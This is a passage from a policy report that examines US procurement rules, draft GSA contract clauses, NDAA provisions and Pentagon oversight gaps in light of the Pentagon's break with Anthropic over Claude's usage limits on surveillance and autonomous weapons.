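France might not need a penalty. Under French administrative law, a public authority can change a contract without the supplier's consent, within limits, or end it in the public interest, provided it compensates the supplier. A 2023 law also widened the government's power to requisition goods and services when the country is under threat. If Mistral insisted on an ethical restriction, the ministry could try to remove that restriction from the contract and pay for the change. The ministry can run published weights itself, so it would then need little further help from Mistral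 to use the model as it wished.

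## US rules and bills on buying AI

American rules on buying AI come from the White House budget office, the General Services Administration (GSA) and Congress. Most of the rules that could have affected the Claude dispute exempt classified systems, came too late or are still drafts.

### The White House memorandum on lock-in

In its memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, issued on 3 April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". AI contracts must include terms that keep a change of supplier from becoming "cost-prohibitive". These terms can cover the portability of data and models, help in passing knowledge to a successor, and rights to code produced under the contract. Contracts must also "permanently prohibit" suppliers from training commercial models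 on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent.

The memorandum applies to most federal agencies, but it exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI bought "for use as a component of a National Security System". By law that category includes systems for intelligence work and for commanding forces, so the memorandum does not cover Maven. It may cover GenAI.mil, at least for ordinary office work.

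The exemption removes the protection against lock-in where switching suppliers is hardest. A military headquarters in the middle of a war has more to lose from lock-in than an office that drafts letters. The case for the exemption is that classified systems have their own security rules, and a budget office that mostly deals with civilian agencies may not know what a targeting system needs.

M-25-22 would not have covered Claude even without the exemption. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to renewals after that date. By then Claude had been in Palantir's classified software for ten months.

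### The GSA's "any lawful Government purpose" clause

In March 2026, within weeks of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, the GSA published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for the AI contracts it runs on behalf of other agencies. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms. It had no exemption for national security systems but covered only purchases through the GSA.

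The draft did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its parameters, so refusals learned in training could probably have stayed. But a filter that the supplier ran separately could not have blocked lawful work on policy grounds. The agency and the contractor could agree to revise the licence for a particular order, so a lab could have kept a red line, but only by persuading each customer to accept it.

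The government's best argument for such a clause is uniformity, since staff would not have to learn each supplier's list of forbidden uses. The main objection came from companies that resell other firms' models. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would be responsible for an AI lab's compliance, although its only agreement with the lab might be a standard online contract it cannot negotiate.

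In June the GSA revised its proposed clause, dropping both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on policy-based refusals, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Under the new version, the government could use a model only for the purposes in its contract, and only through commercially available features. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that a contractor would get written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government could end its contract for cause.

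According to Alston & Bird, the revised clause would apply to the GSA's government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, the catalogue that many agencies buy from. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August. That day, PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but called some of the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers may not know that a contractor is using their model.

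The civilian side of the government abandoned a term close to the one over which the Pentagon had expelled Anthropic. Hegseth's January memorandum on "any lawful use" still governs Pentagon contracts.

### What Congress required for fiscal 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year to set military policy. The act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025, two months before the break. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) covers the act's main AI provisions, which bind the Pentagon itself.

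Section 1533 requires a "standardized assessment framework" for the AI models the Pentagon uses, along with guidelines for buying future ones. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major systems by January 2028. A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year and is not used only for research or testing. Maven easily qualifies, but a small National Security Agency team's experimental use of Mythos might not.

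Congress set no minimum performance standard. Basumallik and colleagues understand why, since a standard written into law could soon be out of date, but they worry that the long timetable could also make the first assessments out of date, because the Pentagon may have already replaced the models assessed.

Section 1513 calls for security standards to protect AI from tampering, including by insiders and through poisoned training data. The Pentagon must apply them to contractors after weighing the benefits against the drawback of "slowing down" AI development. These standards address fears of sabotage more directly than a designation does, because a supplier can see from them what to fix.

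Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. An earlier act requires it to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. These rules matter for OpenAI's contract because its weapons limit depends partly on Pentagon policy. If the Pentagon loosened that policy, Congress would find out, but only afterwards.

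AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes two other sections that affect suppliers. One restricts subscription arrangements in missile defence, so that a contractor cannot make access to a critical capability depend on continued payment. The other stops the government from directing suppliers to alter models for reasons of viewpoint. That might have given Anthropic an argument against an order to retrain Claude, though the Pentagon could have replied that refusing a military task concerns function, not viewpoint.

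### The fiscal 2027 drafts

Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were poor by the time work began on the next act, after a year of public disagreements described in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). The House and Senate armed services committees approved their versions in June, by 44 votes to 12 and 18 to 9 respectively, according to MeriTalk. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 8 December, appears to be a compromise between the two chambers. It is not yet law, and it may change or drop the provisions described here, which come from the earlier versions.

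#### Autonomous weapons

The Senate committee's draft would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), people would have to be able to supervise an autonomous system, intervene and shut it down. The system would also have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a central repository. It could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

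Much of this would turn the 2023 directive into law, which would stop the Pentagon from loosening the basic standard on its own. But that standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require manual control, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite. An officer can assess an area and decide to deploy a weapon there, and the weapon can then operate by itself. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have allowed Claude to operate a weapon this way.

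Supporters of the draft want someone to be answerable when a machine kills the wrong people. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, who says the United States could be "legally and ethically exposed" without a clear human decision-maker. The case against strict rules is that they could slow American forces against an enemy that has none. The committee took this concern seriously, since it also used the draft to urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology.

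Small differences in wording could change which weapons the law covers. The U.S. Congress' *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a separate Senate bill, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets without further human intervention. Another bill in Congress, S. 4697, uses the phrase "identify, select, or engage". Under that definition, a missile launcher that finds targets by itself but waits for an officer to fire would count as autonomous.

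#### Surveillance

The Senate draft would also ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This ban is close to Anthropic's other red line and would apply to the Pentagon whichever lab it bought from. The Pentagon would also have to carry out privacy impact assessments, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

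A ban this broad would need exceptions, for example to let counterintelligence officers follow a foreign spy in Washington. How much the ban added to existing law would depend on how broad those exceptions were and how it treated data the government buys. The Arms Control Association considers the draft's protections less specific than those in rival Democratic bills.

#### Reporting by contractors

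In October a bipartisan group of senators proposed a milder measure. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would make the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The Pentagon would learn more about the models it already uses. But it already has most of the information that Congress lacks about the labs' contracts.

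### Proposals to limit the penalty

Two House proposals dealt with the power to exclude suppliers. One, a Defense Production Act amendment that Representative Sam Liccardo offered in March, would have barred agencies from blacklisting companies for refusing to deploy high-risk technology. Liccardo argued that Anthropic wanted only "reasonable guardrails". The amendment failed in committee, with support split along party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). Briefly reports that an opponent said Congress had not worked out its position on AI and shouldn't "jam it into this amendment".

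Another objection was that a supplier that really was a security risk could refuse a contract term and then claim that the government was punishing it for refusing. Courts would have to work out the real reason for each exclusion, which two courts have already found difficult in Anthropic's case.

Representative George Whitesides proposed a more modest amendment, which would require the Pentagon to notify domestic suppliers with a facility clearance and give them "an opportunity to respond" when it acts on a supply chain risk. The House Armed Services Committee (2026) listed it on 4 June in a package of 44 amendments, mostly on unrelated subjects. Anthropic had a facility clearance. In its rehearing petition, the company complains that Hegseth skipped the notice required by Section 4713 on the basis of "a single conclusory sentence", according to Bot Mutiny.

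Under Whitesides's approach, the Pentagon can still exclude a supplier after hearing from it. The government could object that a warning gives a supplier planning sabotage time to act. That objection is weak if the supplier can't access its deployed software, but stronger if the supplier runs the service.

### Testing the rules on the Claude case

The table describes what each rule would have changed if it had been in force, with its current wording and exemptions, when the Pentagon adopted Claude.

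| Rule or proposal | Status | Usable second source? | Faster replacement? | Supplier's limits barred? | Penalty barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | In force | No | Only for unclassified work | No | No |
| GSA clause | Revised draft | No | Slightly, under the March draft's rules on exporting data | Under the March draft, for GSA purchases; not under the June draft | No |
| Fiscal 2026 act | Law | No | Perhaps, once standard tests exist | No | No |
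| Senate's fiscal 2027 draft | Passed by committee in June | No | No | No | No |
| October reporting bill | Proposed | No | No | No | No |
| Whitesides amendment | Before a House committee in June | No | No | No | No, but Anthropic would have had notice and a chance to respond |
| Liccardo amendment | Failed in March | No | No | No | Probably |

None of these rules or bills would have given the Pentagon a second model ready to use. The closest is President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, which told agencies to prepare for rapid adoption of models "from multiple vendors". Its 120-day period ended on 3 October. Even if the Pentagon could buy a model faster, connecting it to Maven would still take work, and a later president can cancel the memorandum. Congress has made it national policy to keep two launch vehicles for military satellites, but has set no such policy for AI.

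Portability rules would have given the Pentagon only limited help in switching labs. The GSA's March draft counted prompts as government data, which agencies could export in a standard format. Under that draft, the Pentagon could have taken its Maven prompts to another lab, but someone would still have had to rewrite them for the new model.

Purchasing rules also do little to slow a determined administration. On the evening of 27 February the GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from its main purchasing schedule, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*. M-25-22, which was in force at the time, advises agencies to set criteria for ending their use of an AI system and suggests that changes in cost, performance or a supplier's requirements may be reasons to reconsider. But it does not stop an agency from dropping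 a supplier for other reasons.

### Who would enforce limits inside the Pentagon?

If suppliers can't set limits, the Pentagon has to police itself. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how well the Pentagon was doing this. The Pentagon calls its approach "Responsible AI", and its digital and AI office, the CDAO, is mainly responsible for overseeing it.

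A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the Pentagon's AI oversight office, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, the month of the ultimatum to Anthropic, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The office told the GAO that it was unlikely to fill the others while it reorganised, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

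The council that coordinates this work across the military did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In those months, Claude became available on secret networks, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, and four labs received their agreements. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. The council has met since, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and the GAO warned that it "is at risk of lapsing again".

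The office's place in the hierarchy is also a problem. It used to report to the deputy defense secretary, but in August 2025 the Pentagon put it under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The under secretary, Emil Michael, negotiated to remove suppliers' limits on risky uses of AI, so the staff who should question those uses work for him. The January strategy also changed the definition of Responsible AI, which the GAO notes now includes using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications.

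Oversight is better in parts of the armed forces. The GAO surveyed ten military services and agencies about one AI project each, and nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps towards them. But the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems, and the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models were too opaque. Ten projects are also too few to represent the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted by February.

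The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. New laws would give the same officials more work. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Statute, purchasing rule or contract?

The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues for putting limits in the fiscal 2027 act. In February, Alan Rozenshtein similarly blamed the dispute on Congress's failure to set rules. A law is public and binds the Pentagon whichever lab it uses. Elected officials would also write it, which addresses the government's complaint that nobody elected Anthropic.

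If Congress banned a use of AI, the ban would immediately narrow every existing Pentagon contract that permits "all lawful uses", because those contracts cover only what the law allows. xAI, which has published no limits of its own, would in effect gain some without negotiating. The Pentagon could hardly call these limits a supplier's veto, since they would come from Congress.

But Congress is slow, and a law is hard to enforce when the activity it covers is secret. OpenAI and the Pentagon improved their surveillance clause in a weekend, while the assessment framework in the fiscal 2026 act will take about a year and a half. People the military watched unlawfully might never find out, and without evidence they would struggle to get a case into court. Enforcement would depend mainly on inspectors, congressional committees and the Pentagon's thinly staffed offices.

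Purchasing rules are quicker to write and can cover many suppliers at once. The executive branch can also rewrite them quickly, as the GSA did between March and June, and can just as easily use them to forbid as to protect suppliers' limits. They are better suited to portability, testing and notice of new versions, where an agency and its contractors may both want standard terms, than to deciding which wars AI may be used in.

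Contracts make the most use of what a lab knows about its product. A lab and its customer can change a clause each time a model becomes more reliable, which is too often for Congress to pass a new law. But the terms may stay secret, limits differ between labs, and a supplier may be unable to see a breach or afraid to complain about one.

Anthropic's two limits should therefore be handled differently. Congress should decide whether to allow mass surveillance, because that concerns citizens' rights and should not depend on which company won a contract. Anthropic based its ban on lethal autonomous warfare on Claude's unreliability, which can change with each version. A law could require proof that any model used in a weapon is reliable enough, and let the lab and the military's testers determine whether a particular version meets that standard. The lab and the military would still be in dispute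 if the testers approved a model that the lab thought unsafe.
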